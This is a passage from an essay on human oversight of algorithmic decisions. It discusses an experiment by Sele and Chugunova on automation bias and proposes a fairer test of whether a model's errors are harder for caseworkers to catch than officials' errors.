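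These studies are small, and the interviews describe how people work without measuring how well they do it. Still, the studies show that skilled people with plenty of information can miss mistakes, so it is hard to blame missing information alone. The overseers often had access to the evidence but didn't know which evidence mattered. This may be because agents fail in ways that people don't expect, which would support the explanation that agents reason differently from people. But programmers also overlook defects in their colleagues' code. To test whether the difference in reasoning is responsible, researchers would have to give overseers comparable work by people, with defects that were equally hard to find.

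### A model and an equally accurate person

An experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, comes closest to such a comparison. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict from short personal profiles how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could get estimates from a statistical model or from people. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

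Two thirds of the participants preferred the model when they had to accept an estimate as it stood. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could oversee the estimate by adjusting it, but their adjustments made the estimates less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them less. This happened whether the estimates came from people or from the model.

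The result is a problem for the five-step argument, because overseers failed to correct the largest errors whether a person or a model had made them. Participants did adjust the model's estimates less often than people's. Since the estimates were nearly the same, this difference must have come from what participants believed about the source or from who chose which source. It fits automation bias better than an explanation based on differences between how models and people reason.

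However, matching the human estimates to the model's limits what the experiment can test. If models make stranger mistakes than people do, the matching removes the difference that might make a model harder to oversee. The participants also saw the estimates without any grounds, so they had no reasoning to follow in either case. Predicting a test result is also very different from deciding what a disability claim calls for.

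A more direct test would use real decisions by officials and by a model with the same error rate, together with the officials' notes and the best available explanations of the model. Overseers would have enough time, relevant training and a reward for being right. The researchers would hide or switch the source labels on some decisions to separate the effect of the decisions from the effect of knowing who or what had made them. If overseers still missed more of the model's errors than the officials', that would be evidence that the model's decisions are harder for people to supervise. It would not establish a difference in kind, because more practice might close the gap. It isn't clear that anyone has run this experiment.

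The benefit office could try a small version with old files, but the sample would have to be large. If the officials and the model had each made 20 errors, and caseworkers caught 12 of the officials' and 9 of the model's, the difference could easily be due to chance.
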